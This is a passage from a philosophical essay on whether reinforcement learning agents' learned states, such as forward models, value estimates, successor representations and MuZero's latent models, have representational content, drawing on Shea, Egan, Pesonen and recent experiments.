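- If it happens during the reach, the model predicts 30 and the next reading is 25, but the leaf is at 30. The hand closes at 30 and catches the leaf.

Misrepresentation can explain the robot's failure only if the prediction is about the leaf, because the prediction is then false when the robot misses and true when it succeeds. If the prediction is only about the algorithm's next state, these truth values are reversed.

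Someone who prefers the first interpretation can still explain both outcomes. When the robot misses, the prediction is right about the formal state, but the formal state no longer corresponds to the leaf. When it succeeds, two errors of 5 cm cancel out. This explanation is consistent, but including the next sensor reading adds nothing, because the hand has already closed by the time that reading arrives. Shea's test favours the leaf for the same reason. The robot's task is to catch leaves, and the correlation between the prediction and the next reading helps explain how it does so only if we add that readings correlate with leaves. The guidance theory supports the same conclusion, since a robot that monitors the reading to find out where the leaf is resembles the engineer who watches a gauge to monitor the pressure.

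Rusanen and colleagues could instead say that the formal state is the quantity the designers had in mind when they defined the state space, the leaf's position, rather than the camera's reading. The prediction would then be false exactly when the robot misses. But then the synthetic environment is a description of the physical one, and it is hard to maintain that the forward model isn't about real leaves.

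Their position is much more plausible for an agent that only plays chess or moves through a simulated maze. The formal state doesn't represent a physical object like the leaf, so the model only has to get the game or simulation right. Even the leaf-catching robot's model can be about the leaf without describing it fully, just as MuZero's objective allows its latent states to omit whatever doesn't affect reward, value or policy.

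Not every failure is a misrepresentation. Shea accepts that after a brain lesion, for example, the explanation of behaviour may lie in the vehicles rather than their contents. Similarly, if a wire comes loose inside the robot's network, we should explain the resulting failure by the loose wire.

An enactivist will object that explaining the knocked-camera case doesn't require content either. The robot's internal state now covaries with the leaf's position differently than it did during training, so the hand goes to the wrong place. This explanation is correct as far as it goes, and it also explains why the robot misses from every starting position and why straightening the camera cures all the misses at once. The disagreement is over whether a state is *false* when it has lost the relation on which its past success depended. Shea and Millikan say yes, because the history of success sets a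 standard of correctness. Hutto and Myin accept that such a history can direct the state at the leaf, but they deny that the state is false when it fails to do what training shaped it to do.

### Reward, value and the error signal

Value estimates look less like descriptions of the world than forward models do. Rusanen and colleagues hold that a reward signal has no satisfaction conditions, so there is nothing for it to be right or wrong about. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and it is more rewarding for a hungry animal than for a full one. Neither the cat nor the full animal is mistaken about sugar. Two agents in the same physical world can have different reward functions without either function being more accurate. Rusanen and colleagues therefore think there is no question of whether a reward signal means glucose, grapefruit, or something else.

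A value estimate can at least be too high or too low. Shea goes further in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), arguing that the signal an agent uses to correct such estimates is about the content of another representation.

His argument draws on Wolfram Schultz's work on dopamine neurons in monkeys. When a monkey gets an unexpected squirt of juice, the neurons fire more. Once the monkey has learned that a light or sound comes about a second before the juice, the neurons respond to this cue instead of the juice. If the cue comes but the juice doesn't, their firing drops when the juice was due. We would expect this pattern if the neurons signaled the difference between actual and expected reward, but not if they signaled reward alone.

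In the simple case that Shea analyses, an agent has an estimate Vᵢ of the reward for each action, and the feedback r comes immediately. With no later reward to consider, the temporal-difference error and the correction reduce to

δ = r − Vᵢ

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + αδ

where α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for reaching is 0.6, the reach succeeds and earns 1, and α is 0.1. The error is 0.4, and the estimate rises to 0.64. On Shea's account, the error signal has the descriptive content that the agent's estimate differs from the current feedback by 0.4, and the directive content that the estimate should go up in proportion. If noise turned the signal into 0.7, it would misrepresent the difference, and the estimate would rise too far.

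For a signal to be metarepresentational, Shea requires that its correctness conditions involve the content of another representation. A remark that a price tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is about a representation but not its content, while "That's more than last week" is about the content. The error signal meets this requirement if the estimate has content.

A correct error signal doesn't imply that the estimate was false. Suppose the reach succeeds 60% of the time, so that an estimate of 0.6 is exactly right. Each success still produces an error of 0.4 and each failure an error of −0.6, and the signal is correct about the difference every time. The corrections cancel out on average:

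0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0

Shea's argument is compatible with most of what Rusanen and colleagues say. The feedback can be a bare quantity without satisfaction conditions, and the error signal can still be right or wrong about how far the estimate is from that quantity. Both views assume that the estimate represents expected reward, which gives it a modest connection to the world. If the wind picks up and the reach now succeeds only 30% of the time, the wind makes an estimate of 0.6 wrong, even though the estimate doesn't represent wind.

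Pain and Mann extend Shea's argument to systems that predict their sensory input. The error signal in such a system is about the prediction, not the whole model that produced it. If the robot with the knocked camera had such a signal, the signal would be zero when the hand misses, because the prediction matches the reading. An agent can therefore have an accurate error signal and still be wrong about the leaf.

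De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, argues that the reward signal in people and animals can be misleading. In a standard algorithm, the same number trains the agent and defines what it should maximise. De Font-Reaulx separates these roles by treating natural reward signals as evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", that the mind tries to estimate, much as signals from the retina are evidence about distance. Retinal signals update the representation of depth, but they are not what it represents. Someone who wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories and then wants it less has revised a value estimate by inference, with no new reward.

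On this proposal, a sweet taste can be misleading, as an optical illusion can. If basic value depended on healthy eating and the reward signal depended on sugar, an agent that learned only from the signal would not learn the right values. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an estimate of it accurate. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness and whose psychology we can explain fully even if nothing is holy. So the proposal gives value estimates a target beyond the reward signal, but not necessarily one in the environment. It also doesn't apply to an ordinary Q-learner. If a faulty touch sensor rewards our robot for grabbing a glove, a high value for gloves is correct by the algorithm's only standard, even though the engineers didn't intend it.

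### Content as a gloss

Perhaps no fact about the forward model settles whether it is about the reading or the leaf. Frances Egan defends a deflationary account of this kind. In the Brains Blog precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that a state must stand in a special relation to a thing to represent it. She also denies that content is essential to a state, since a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none. On her view, we attribute content for pragmatic reasons. New Books Network's *Deflating Mental Representation* describes these attributions, as she understands them, as abstract glosses of neural mechanisms.

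The robot's mechanism is the network and its updates. To explain how the robot catches leaves, we gloss its state as a prediction about a leaf, but "the next reading will be 30" may be a more useful gloss when we are testing the learning algorithm. Egan could accept both glosses, whereas Rusanen and colleagues have to choose one. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026) presents Egan's account as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, so we shouldn't take it to mean that content is a fiction.

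Hutto and Myin discuss deflationary views in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*. Their earlier arguments assumed an opponent who thinks that states really carry content, but a deflationist may regard talk of representation as little more than a convenient label. If so, it isn't clear that the deflationist and the enactivist disagree about the robot. Both can give the same causal explanation of its behavior, to which the deflationist adds a representational gloss. The deflationist still has to explain why some glosses are so much more convenient than others. The two knocked-camera cases suggest that the leaf gloss is convenient because it tracks when the robot succeeds. But a realist like Shea will say that tracking success is what makes the gloss true.

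### Models that are good enough

Pesonen also puts use before accuracy in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, starting from models in science. You can show a friend the layout of Lithuania with a saltshaker, a pepper mill and a mug. The pepper mill then represents Kaunas, although studying it won't teach anyone about Kaunas. Whether something is a good model depends on who uses it and for what. Scientists often use models that are literally false of their targets, because a simplified model can explain or predict what a more accurate one would obscure.

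Pesonen explains what a mental model represents by appeal to interaction, since nobody stipulates what it stands for. An agent that repeatedly pursues goals in some setting develops a model of the aspects that matter there, and the model represents those aspects for that agent and for those tasks. Accuracy is one measure of whether the model is adequate, but a model doesn't have to be accurate to represent.

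Model-based reinforcement learning is one of Pesonen's main illustrations. A model-free agent's stored values change slowly. When somebody gets a new task at work, the office looks the same but the old values are suddenly wrong. Relearning would overwrite them, and the person would need them again if the old task came back. Pesonen argues that the brain avoids this by keeping track of contexts and associating each with its own rules about which actions lead to which outcomes. These rules work as a predictive model of the task, and a person can apply them in a setting that only resembles the old one.

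Pesonen agrees with Rusanen and colleagues that veridicality is the wrong test for a forward model. Pesonen holds that a crude model that treats the air as still can be a model of real leaves if it is good enough for catching them. Rusanen and colleagues instead conclude that because the model need not be accurate, it is about something else. Pesonen's conclusion seems better supported, because a simplified model of a thing is still a model of that thing.

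On this account, something counts as a model because it supports useful inferences about its target. The weakness is that we need to know what the target is before we can judge the inferences. Interaction narrows this down, but the robot interacts with both the leaf and the camera's readings. The task of catching leaves makes the leaf the target, and an agent trained to predict readings for their own sake would have a different task.

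### Learning from a mistake

Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, think that deflationists and enactivists both underestimate mistakes. In their example, Alice wants to get to the university and waits at a bus stop that has no timetable. She remembers that the bus comes at 9:05, but the service ended the day before, so waiting won't get her there. A rational person who had represented the situation adequately would have chosen a better means. Alice is rational, so she must have represented her situation inadequately.

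The argument is valid, but it shows only that Alice failed to represent her situation adequately, which is also true of an agent that represents nothing. To show that she misrepresented it, we need the further claim that she acted on something she took to be true, which an enactivist denies for simpler agents. Bielecka and Miłkowski answer that critics must explain how agents without content can act rationally and fail. That seems a reasonable demand in the case of Alice, who could tell us when she expected the bus, but a critic can quite easily explain a robot's failure by saying that training left it with a habit that no longer works.

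Bielecka and Miłkowski have a second argument for unconscious processes. In some experiments, people learn to hold back a movement in response to a signal that is masked so that they don't consciously see it. If their performance improves, they can't have corrected a conscious belief about the signal. Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that some unconscious mechanism misrepresented the situation and then corrected itself.

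Bielecka and Miłkowski don't extend this to everything that learns from errors. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine by responding to its speed, and detects a discrepancy without representing one. Machine learning also computes the difference between expected and actual values, but they say this doesn't make the resulting network representational. Many trained networks no longer detect any discrepancy once they are in use, although one that keeps updating might track its own accuracy, as Buckner suggests. Bielecka and Miłkowski require a later mechanism that is sensitive to whether a state is accurate, and not just to its physical properties. A controller that compares two independent measurements of the engine's speed could meet this condition.

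This standard is stricter than Shea's, under which a simple learner that subtracts its estimate from the feedback has a metarepresentation. Under the stricter standard, that subtraction may be no more semantic than the governor's response.

The leaf-catching robot can be on either side of their line, depending on its sensors. With only a camera and a reward for each catch, it learns after the knock that closing the hand at the predicted position no longer brings a reward, and the values of its actions fall. With a touch sensor that registers where along the rail the hand brushes against a leaf, it can also correct its estimate of where the leaf is. If the camera gives 30 and the sensor gives 35, the robot learns over several reaches to add 5 to every camera reading. This correction also helps with movements for which it has received no new reward.

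Rusanen and colleagues could say that the touch signal is just another formal state, so the robot has only made its synthetic environment more consistent. But the two sensors work independently, and their corrected readings agree because there is one leaf in one place. An enactivist can still redescribe the correction as causal recalibration, but that description has to include a state that the robot adjusts to match the leaf's position, even when no reward yet depends on the adjustment.

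## What happens to a learned state when the policy changes

The agent in the six rooms formed its latent states while heading for G. Suppose it now follows another policy, because someone has moved the reward or engineers have replaced the part of the network that selects moves. The weights that compute its latent states can stay unchanged. If those states have content beyond their role in action, some of that content should survive the change of policy.

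### Accuracy, use and content

A new policy can make the predictions an agent computes from a learned state less accurate. It can also change how the rest of the agent uses the state, and it may change the state's content. Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes, and they can trace use by finding which parts of the network respond to the state. To determine whether and how the content changed, they also need a theory of content.

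A state can become inaccurate without losing its content, because only a state with content can be inaccurate. A street map printed before a bridge closed misleads drivers because it still shows the bridge as open. Similarly, if a room is now worth nothing, an estimate of 0.81 is too high only if it is still an estimate of that room's value.

Whether a state becomes less accurate when the policy changes can also depend on which content we give it. Suppose the agent's internal state in R includes a prediction about B. If the prediction is "the agent will be in B next", it becomes false when the agent starts walking to H instead. If it is "the agent will be in B next if it heads for G", it stays true but becomes less useful.

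### A code made of future visits

The successor representation is a good test case because a policy is part of its definition. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, proposed it on the grounds that an agent should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them. The code for a state s is a list with one number for each state s′:

M_π(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s ]

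The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. Each number is therefore the expected count of visits to s′ when the agent starts in s and follows the policy π, with later visits counting for less. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies the visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results:

V_π(s) = Σ M_π(s, s′) R(s′)

In the six rooms, suppose again that the agent collects a reward of 1 with one further action after it arrives, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Under the policy that heads for G, the codes are:

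| Starting room | L | A | G | B | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With the reward in G, room R is worth 0.81. If the reward doubles, the agent only has to update the reward for G, and the value of every room doubles at once. A Q-learner would have to walk the routes again, because it stores only the totals. The agent can also adjust to some changes in where the reward is. If the reward moves to B, the agent gets the right value for R, 0.9, because its old route from R passes through B.

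Now suppose the reward moves to H, and the agent finds this out by starting a few episodes there. Its code for R assigns no visits to H, so

V(R) = 0 × 1 = 0

though H is next door and the right value is 0.9. An agent that compares the neighbouring rooms before each move will still find the reward from R, because H itself has a value of 1. But it will be lost in B, where both neighbours have a value of 0.

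A one-step transition model does not have this fault, because it contains the entry "from R, a move away from G leads to H" however rarely the agent makes that move. Once a planner is given the new reward, it calculates values of 0.9 for R, 0.81 for B, and so on back along the line. But an agent that had never made that move from R would have no data for the entry.

On this reading, the code for R is still accurate about the old policy. An agent that heads for G from R never visits H, so the 0 is correct. The agent misuses the code by treating the value of R under the old policy as its value under the best one.

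Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated nearly the same case in a larger maze. Their agent learned to reach a reward from two starting places. Its usual route from one of them avoided a corner of the maze. They then put a bigger reward in that corner and started the agent there so that it would discover the reward. When they returned the agent to the starting place whose route avoided the corner, it still headed for the smaller reward. Agents of this type failed this test at every parameter setting.

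Blocking a passage causes a different problem. Suppose the reward is still in G and someone blocks the way from B to G. An agent that starts in B discovers this and corrects its code for B. But its code for R still predicts 0.81 visits to G, so in S the agent values the two doors equally, even though the right door now leads to a dead end.

Russek and colleagues tried two fixes. In the first, the agent stores how often each room follows each other room under its usual policy, and recalculates the expected visits before every decision. This agent can handle the blocked passage but not a reward in H, because H never follows R under its usual policy. In the second, the agent uses the time between decisions to replay remembered transitions, and updates its code as though it would then take the best action for the current rewards. After 10,000 replays, the agent in the maze headed for the bigger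 reward. To cope with a new policy, an agent therefore needs a record of where each action leads that doesn't depend on how often it takes that action.

It can also help to form the code under a policy that favours no goal. Suppose the agent wandered along the line at random before there was any reward, so that no episode ended. Its expected discounted visits to H are then:

| L | A | G | B | R | H |
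|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.01 | 1.53 | 2.38 | 3.77 |

These numbers wrongly predict what the agent will do once it wants to reach H, but they can still guide it there. They rise with every step towards H, so an agent that always moves to the neighbouring room with the higher number takes the shortest route. Russek and colleagues found the same when they simulated a classic type of rat experiment. After exploring a maze at random, their agent learned where a reward was and could take the shortest path to it without further practice.

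### Moved rewards and changed routes in people

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported experiments on whether people use a successor representation. In the first, 58 participants watched short sequences of images that led to rewards, and learned which starting image led to the larger reward. The researchers then showed them only the later parts of the sequences, after swapping either the final rewards or the links between the second and third images. Both swaps made the other starting image the better choice. Someone who plans with a one-step model should adjust equally well to both swaps, but someone who relies on a successor representation should adjust only to the swapped rewards.

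People changed their preferences more after the rewards moved than after the links changed. But they also adapted to the new links to some extent, which a pure successor representation doesn't allow. Momennejad and colleagues therefore proposed that people combine a successor representation with model-based planning. The response times fit this proposal, because people took longest to answer after the links changed, when they would have most needed to plan. People showed the same difference in a second experiment, in which they chose their own moves.

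In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) adapted the task for 520 people who drank alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Participants moved through either a virtual apartment, looking for cash, or a virtual bar, collecting drinks. In one condition, much like moving the reward to H, a new reward appeared somewhere they had had no reason to visit.

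The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment task adapted to reward changes that called for a new policy about as well as to other reward changes. When the transitions changed, they switched routes no more often than people did when no switch was needed. The ordinary successor representation can't explain this difference, because it should fail after both policy and transition changes. A code formed under a random policy could explain it, and so could a planner that learns about rewards faster than about transitions.

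Musial and colleagues prefer the random-policy explanation, which fitted the choices slightly better. They also note that people responded faster after changed transitions than after changed rewards, which would be odd if people were planning. Momennejad and colleagues found the opposite. Musial and colleagues arrived at their explanation only after seeing the results, and accept that the data don't rule out the planner. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely less on a code like this and more on model-free learning, so the same kind of task may not always engage the same kind of state.

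These experiments can show whether a person's stored predictions depend on an earlier policy, but they can't establish what the predictions are about. This is because a code for which states a random policy would visit can lead to nearly the same choices as a slowly updated map of the environment.

### What MuZero's model predicts about other policies

MuZero's model takes an action as an input, so in principle it can evaluate any policy, as a one-step transition model can. But its training covers only the actions that the agent took. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the model works for other actions.

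They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic. Training lasted 100,000, one million and 500,000 steps respectively, and the researchers saved each agent's weights at several points along the way. To test a model, they gave it a starting state and a sequence of h actions, and compared the rewards it predicted, r̂, with the real ones:

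error = | Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₖ |

with k running from 0 to h − 1. To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the real and predicted totals over the sequences that the policy would produce.

The error was close to zero over short sequences for the policy the agent was following at the time. It grew steadily as the sequences approached the length used in training (ten steps for the first two tasks and five for Breakout). The model therefore wasn't fully value equivalent to the environment, even for the policy that supplied its data.

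He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task, and of four actions in the other two, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error, in all three environments and throughout training.

Many unlikely sequences are foolish, so an agent might not need to predict them well. The researchers therefore also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn noticeably different rewards. When the researchers extended the test to 50 steps, the errors were much larger and the mismatch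 between models and policies was clearer.

This matters for planning, because an agent can't find a better policy by searching in a model that gives that policy the wrong value. MuZero's search normally also uses a learned value function to score the positions where the search stops, and a learned policy prior to suggest which actions to try. He and colleagues replaced the value function's scores with random play inside the model, and gave every action the same prior probability. In the pole task, searching this way with the learned model worked to some extent, but much less well than with the true rules. In the landing task and Breakout, it failed completely.

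With the policy prior restored, planning in the learned model beat the prior alone in the pole and landing tasks, though by much less than planning with the true rules did. It didn't beat the prior in Breakout.

The prior helps to hide the model's errors. At each point in the search, MuZero tries the action with the highest score

Q(z, a) + c · p(a | z) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

where z is the latent state, p(a | z) is the prior probability of the action, N(z, a) is how often the search has tried it from z, N(z) is the total for all actions, and c is a weight that changes slowly. Suppose two untried actions have the same Q-value but priors of 0.99 and 0.01. The second term is then 99 times larger for the first action. The search therefore spends most of its time on actions like those in the training data, where the model is most accurate. He and colleagues checked this in the pole task after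 2,000 training steps, and found that the model made smaller errors on the paths that the search tried with the prior than on those it tried without it.

A MuZero agent in the six rooms that always heads for G could have the same weakness. In R, the prior for moving away from G would be close to zero. The search would hardly ever try that move, so a false prediction about it would do no harm until the reward moved to H.

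If such a model's predictions for familiar moves represent what those moves lead to, its predictions for untried moves seem to do the same, though often falsely. The same function produces both kinds of prediction, and the search uses both in the same way. One could argue instead that the model doesn't represent the untried moves at all, because training never shaped its predictions for them and so there is no standard for them to meet.

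He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mostly by giving the agent richer representations of value and policy, and only a little by finding better policies. They warn against applying their results to methods with other training signals. Their agents were also small, with latent states of eight and ten numbers in the first two tasks.

### Richer training and new rewards

An obvious remedy is to train the model on more than reward, value and policy. Two years earlier, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, had added self-supervised losses to MuZero, training signals that come from the observations themselves. In one version, the agent also had to reconstruct the image on the screen; in another, identify which later image followed from the current one and the actions taken; and in a third, predict its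 own later latent states.

Procgen is a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels. After training on 500 levels of each game, plain MuZero had an average score of 0.50 on new levels, where 1 is the maximum. The score rose to 0.57 when MuZero also learned to reconstruct images, to 0.63 when it learned to recognise later images instead, and to 0.64 when it learned to predict latent states. A similar agent without a model scored 0.36.

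Anand and colleagues examined what the latent states contained by training a separate network to turn them back into images, without letting it influence the states. In the game Chaser, they could recover the character's exact position from plain MuZero's current state, but not from the state that its model predicted for five steps later. When MuZero was also trained to reconstruct images, they could recover the position from both. This comparison uses pictures from only two games, so it doesn't give a general measure of accuracy, but it suggests that MuZero's objective can let predicted states lose information that the game still depends on.

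A new reward function is a harder test than a new level, which keeps the same rules for earning reward, and the extra training signals didn't help with it. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 45 tasks for a simulated robot arm and then gave them new tasks with the same arm. Plain MuZero succeeded in 77.2% of attempts on the training tasks and 17.7% on the new ones. With reconstruction as an extra training signal, it succeeded in 74.9% and 18.5%. When agents trained on only ten tasks, success fell from 97.6% on those tasks to 26.5% on new ones without reconstruction, and from 97.8% to 25.0% with it.

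These drops don't show that the states lacked information the new tasks needed. The agents had to work out what earned reward in the new tasks, which they couldn't have learned from even a perfect model of the arm. When Anand and colleagues trained agents on the new tasks, those with earlier training learned faster than those starting from scratch, so something useful had carried over. Reconstruction again didn't clearly speed up learning.

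Anand and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak transfer. The training data came from behaviour suited to the old tasks, and the states may give too much weight to features that mattered there. The agents may also have explored too little to find the new rewards, or remembered too few past images to recognise the task. Only the first two explanations would be faults in the model or its states. A fall in reward after a change of goal is therefore poor evidence about content unless researchers also test the states directly.

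### A new policy on the same weights

Suppose engineers move the reward to H, freeze the weights that compute X (the state that the agent enters in both L and R), and train a new policy on top of those weights. The agent still can't make different moves in L and R, but it can always take the right door out of S and then, in X, move away from G, so it now reaches H by the shortest route.

Once the agent always takes the door to R, X occurs only in R. If the agent used to take each door half the time, the probability that it is in R when it enters X has risen from 0.5 to 1, with no change in the weights. A state's correlations therefore depend on the agent's policy, because the policy affects where the agent goes.

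On the guidance theory, the content of X has changed, because X now guides the agent towards H. X is also now in error in L, where it used to guide the agent correctly, because an agent placed in L enters X, moves away from G and stays where it is. Interactivism gives a similar answer, since X now presupposes that moving away from G leads to the reward.

Theories that appeal to learning allow content to change in this way, but not necessarily as soon as the policy does. On Dretske's account, X acquires its new content when its current correlations lead the agent to learn the new move. If the engineers had installed a finished policy instead, there would be no such learning, and the old explanation of what X does would no longer apply either. Millikan's theory has a similar problem because the new consumer would have no history of its own, though she might let it take its function from the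 engineers' intentions.

Theories based on structural correspondence give more stable answers, as long as the relevant relations are inside the frozen part. Suppose that part includes a dynamics function that leads from X to Y when the agent imagines moving towards G. The function still matches the layout of the rooms, though the agent no longer enters Y. If structure is enough for content, the content has not changed. Gładziejewski also requires the structure to guide action. If the new policy chooses a move directly from X, without using the dynamics function, then on his theory the function no longer represents the rooms, even though it still matches them.

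A frozen successor representation is a harder case for a correspondence theorist. It still matches the visits the agent would make under the old policy, but not the visits it makes now. The match with the old policy is a reason to say that the content is the same, but it isn't decisive, because the representation can also correspond roughly to the layout of the rooms. The agent might rely on either match, so we need to know how it uses the representation before we can say which match matters to the content.

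The clearest case of content that survives a new policy is a one-step model that a planner uses. The model's entry for the move from R to H is the same whether the agent is heading for G or for H, and it is correct in both cases. But a guidance theorist can accept this. On Rosenberg and Anderson's definition, comparing routes can itself be an action, and the entry plays the same part in that comparison before and after the policy changes. So the entry's content doesn't depend on any one policy, but it could still depend on the entry's role in planning.

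## Whether training on many goals fixes a model of the world

A model-free agent stores values for moves, each relative to one goal, but doesn't store where the moves lead. If it trains on several goals, it has several values for the same move, and together these may be consistent with only one possibility for where the move leads.

### A second goal at H

Suppose the agent in the six rooms now trains on two goals. In some episodes the reward is in G and in others it is in H, and a signal at the start shows which. The rewards work as before, and the discount factor is still 0.9. When the goal is H, the agent can walk through G and out the other side. Under the best policy for each goal, the rooms have these values:

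| Goal | S | L | A | G | B | R | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| H | 0.81 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

When the goal is G, both doors out of S are worth 0.729. When it is H, entering R is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but entering L is worth 0.9 × 0.590, or about 0.53. A model with the doors swapped assigns these two values to the wrong doors, so training on the correct values for H penalises it.

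The agent also can't keep using the single state X for both L and R. With H as the goal, any one value for X is wrong in at least one of the rooms. An agent that works out a door's value from the value of the state behind it would rate both doors equally. X has no single best move either, because the agent has to move towards G in L and away from G in R.

Identifying every room requires the values for both goals. L and R have the same value when the goal is G, and S and B have the same value when it is H, but no two rooms have the same pair of values. If a given door always leads to the same room, anyone with the agent's Q-values can work out which room that is. For example, the left door's Q-values are 0.729 and 0.531. Dividing them by 0.9 gives 0.81 and 0.590, and only L has those values.

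This doesn't work if the doors are unreliable, because doors that lead to different places can have the same Q-values for both goals. A door that leads to L half the time and to R half the time has Q-values of 0.729 and 0.671, and so does a door that leads to L 37% of the time, to A 30% and to H 33%.

### P-learning

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turn this kind of inference into a general method they call P-learning, where P stands for the transition probabilities. P-learning keeps an agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment until it fits them, whereas Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they fit the environment. P-learning requires the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function for each goal, but no further experience of the environment.

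For an action a in state s and a goal g, the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

where r is the reward for arriving in s′ and V is the value of s′ for that goal. We know everything here except P. In the six rooms, arriving earns nothing, so M is just 0.9 times the value of the next room. Each goal supplies one such equation, and together they form a linear system:

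M P(s, a) = Q(s, a)

The matrix M has a row for each goal and a column for each state. P(s, a) is the list of unknown probabilities, and Q(s, a) is the list of the action's Q-values. P-learning starts from a guess P₀ and repeatedly corrects it:

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

Letcher and colleagues prove that if the step size α is small enough, this converges to

P∞ = M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which serves as an inverse when M doesn't have one. The first term is the part of the answer that the Q-values determine, and the second is the part of the original guess that they don't change. For example, if the only goal is the one in G and the original guess is that the left door leads to R, the guess already gives the correct Q-value, 0.729, so P-learning never changes it. If M has full rank, meaning as many independent rows as there are states, the second term disappears and every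 guess leads to the same model. If the Q-values are also exact, this is the true model.

In a deterministic environment, the columns of M only need to differ from one another, which is a much weaker condition. We can then match each action to the one state that fits its Q-values, as we did for the left door. A single goal is enough to make the columns differ for almost every reward function. A lone reward in G is an exception because it makes the line of rooms partly symmetrical, but adding a small random amount to the reward in each room would almost certainly break the ties.

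If chance plays a part, M can have full rank only with at least as many goals as states, seven in our example. With that many goals, almost every choice of rewards again works. Fewer goals are enough if each action has only a few possible next states. If there are at most N, then N − 1 goals usually suffice when we know which states they are, and 2N − 1 when we don't. For example, if we know that the unreliable door leads only to L or R, the goal in H is enough to fix the probabilities.

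In the single-goal comparison of the swapped doors, adding a policy that tossed a coin for every move was also enough. But extra policies can't always replace extra goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three dead ends, which give rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 at every step. Reaching the one with reward 0.5 for certain has the same value as an even chance of the other two, regardless of the agent's policy or discount factor. Letcher and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that, in some environments, the Q-values for every policy and discount factor aren't enough to determine the model if there is only one reward function. A second goal with different rewards in the dead ends can distinguish the two cases.

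### What the extracted models were like

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 68 cells, divided into four rooms, with four possible moves. In the deterministic version, they added random noise to the rewards, and a single goal was enough to recover the transitions without error. In a "windy" version, the agent moves in the chosen direction half the time, 90 degrees to the left of it a quarter of the time, and 90 degrees to the right a quarter of the time. In a third version, four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room.

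To test the extracted models, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside them, for goals the original agents had never had. With four training goals in the windy version, these policies came within about 1% of the best possible return. With 20 goals in the teleporting version, they came within about 0.1%, though the theory guarantees a unique model only with 68 goals. For the windy version, the researchers built into the extraction procedure the fact that a move can only lead to a neighbouring cell or leave the agent where it is, so that information didn't have to come from the Q-values.

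Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state is continuous, so a handful of goals can't cover every possible state. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to one of four positions. The agents' Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, yet the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. This may be because P-learning depends on how the values of neighbouring states relate to each other, so an error that shifts them all in the same direction has little effect on the model. Policies trained inside the model were nearly optimal for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far out, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds, even though the original rewards had depended only on the position of the fingertip.

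In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were nearly identical, with an error between them of 0.00017, about 42 times smaller than their error relative to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can "secretly encode similar models".

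Some of the similarity may also come from the researchers' procedure rather than from the agents. They used the same procedure on both agents, and it represents the next state as the current state plus a learned change that starts close to zero. This is a good first guess in environments where one step changes little. Where the Q-values don't determine the next state, the procedure may lead to the same prediction for both agents. That would explain some of the agreement between the two models, including the errors they share.

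But the procedure can't fully explain a model's accuracy, which also depends heavily on the agent the model comes from, at least in Reacher. In that task, Letcher and colleagues varied the depth and width of the agents' networks, trained ten agents for each of 42 sizes, and extracted a model from each agent in the same way. The rank correlation between an agent's return and its model's error was −0.98, so ranking the networks by performance gave almost the same order as ranking them by model accuracy. Return also had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well policies trained inside the model did on new goals.

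### Models from behaviour alone

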